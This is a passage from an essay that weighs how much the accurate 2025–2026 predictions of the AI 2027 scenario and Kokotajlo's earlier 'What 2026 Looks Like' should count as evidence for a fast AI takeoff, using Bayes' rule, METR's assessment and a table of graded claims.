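This method has an advantage over checking one forecast at a time. AI 2027 connects chips, coding, revenue and research, so it can be wrong in more ways than a single date can. Progress might have stalled in 2025, or companies might have found no customers for agents. Neither happened, which counts more against people who expected a plateau than against AI 2027. However, Kokotajlo doesn't rely heavily on the method. In August he moved his Automated Coder forecast only one month earlier to account for the 75% pace.

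The main objection is that the predictions for 2025 and 2026 were not the controversial ones. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, who accepted being called a skeptic, had expected roughly the same technical progress until the start of 2027. The commenter began to disagree at Agent-2, which seemed to need human researchers only for their better judgment. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* places the dispute at nearly the same point, around when AI automates AI research.

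The AI Digest survey supports the objection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expect human-level AI early and people who expect it late did about equally well. If both groups predict the next year about equally well, that year's results are a poor test of which group is right about the next decade.

Bayes' rule shows how much a successful prediction should count:

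new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the believers are right / chance if the doubters are right)

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that people who expected a fast takeoff gave some 2026 result, such as a certain benchmark score, a 70% chance, and people who doubted there would be one gave the same result 60%. If the result happens, the odds of a fast takeoff rise by a factor of 70/60, which raises its chance from 20% to about 23%.

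Now suppose that believers gave a 40% chance to a different result, such as AI clearly speeding up AI research, and doubters gave it only 5%. If it happens, the odds rise eightfold, to 2 to 1, and the chance goes from 20% to 67%. The believers thought this result less likely than the first one, but it moves the odds much more because the doubters expected it so much less than the believers did.

A long list of successes doesn't solve the problem. Five independent results of the first kind would raise the chance from 20% to 35%, but the results in AI 2027 are not independent, because better models raise coding scores, time horizons and revenue together. Seven correct predictions about computing power may be little more informative than two or three.

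METR's November assessment is closer to the second kind of evidence, but its uncertainty makes it weaker. Suppose there was also a 20% chance that such an assessment would report an acceleration caused by AI when there was none. Believers would then see a 52% chance of a positive report (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20), and doubters a 24% chance (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20). A positive report would multiply the odds by only 2.2, raising the chance from 20% to 35% instead of 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but the reaction to METR's report should depend as much on how often such a report would be wrong as on how surprising its conclusion is.

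Tadepalli adds that even if the report is correct, it tests only part of the disagreement. Many people who doubt a fast takeoff accept that AI may automate AI research. They expect the delay to come afterward, when AI has to become superhuman in other kinds of work and needs data that it can't produce in a computer. They can accept everything METR found and still reject the prediction of superintelligence in 2027, but the findings should considerably change the mind of anyone whose only doubt was about automating research.

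A blogger who reviewed AI 2027's record argued that the opposing views would lead to much the same predictions until AI was already very strong. Lifland disagreed and expected plenty of evidence before then, but he worried that people would not change their minds without an obvious turning point. In February his group also predicted that by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would start in 2027. That still looks right, even though the authors have become much more confident.

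### An earlier test from 2021

Kokotajlo's first scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", covered a longer period than AI 2027 has so far. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its claims:

| Year described | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. The numbers are small, so the exact decline is uncertain, but one would expect accuracy to fall in a story where each year builds on the last. AI 2027's accuracy in 2025 and 2026 may therefore not carry over to 2027.

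In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about what his earlier forecast got right and wrong. Kokotajlo had foreseen that models would reason through notes to themselves, and that developers would then organize several models into "bureaucracies" whose members check one another's work, much like today's groups of agents. He was wrong about the timing of American restrictions on chip exports to China, which he predicted for 2024 but which began in 2022.

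Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that AI would flood politics with propaganda and censorship until, by 2026, liberals and conservatives in the West used entirely separate technology. He accepts that this prediction basically failed, though he thinks hidden influence is hard to measure. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage, but they were late and the shortage got worse.

Kokotajlo's story correctly predicted capable agents in 2025 but was wrong about how developers would create them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He also overlooked the cost of processing video when he predicted that assistants would play games with their users. A similar error about how AI automates research could matter much more in AI 2027, because the speed of the takeoff depends on the details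 of that automation.

When Collier asked how much the success of the 2021 scenario should count in favor of AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 covers fewer years, which makes it easier to predict accurately. The 2021 scenario covered the steps from models that predict text to chatbots, written reasoning and agents, but AI 2027 adds large organizations of agents, models that keep learning, new designs for AI and an intelligence explosion in less than three years.

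Selection bias is another reason for caution. People still discuss the 2021 scenario because its predictions turned out well, and most of the failed predictions from that year are forgotten. Still, Kokotajlo foresaw several developments that few others did, which is good evidence that he can predict where an existing technology is going over the next few years. The scenario can't show whether he is right about a takeoff, because nothing like one happens in it.
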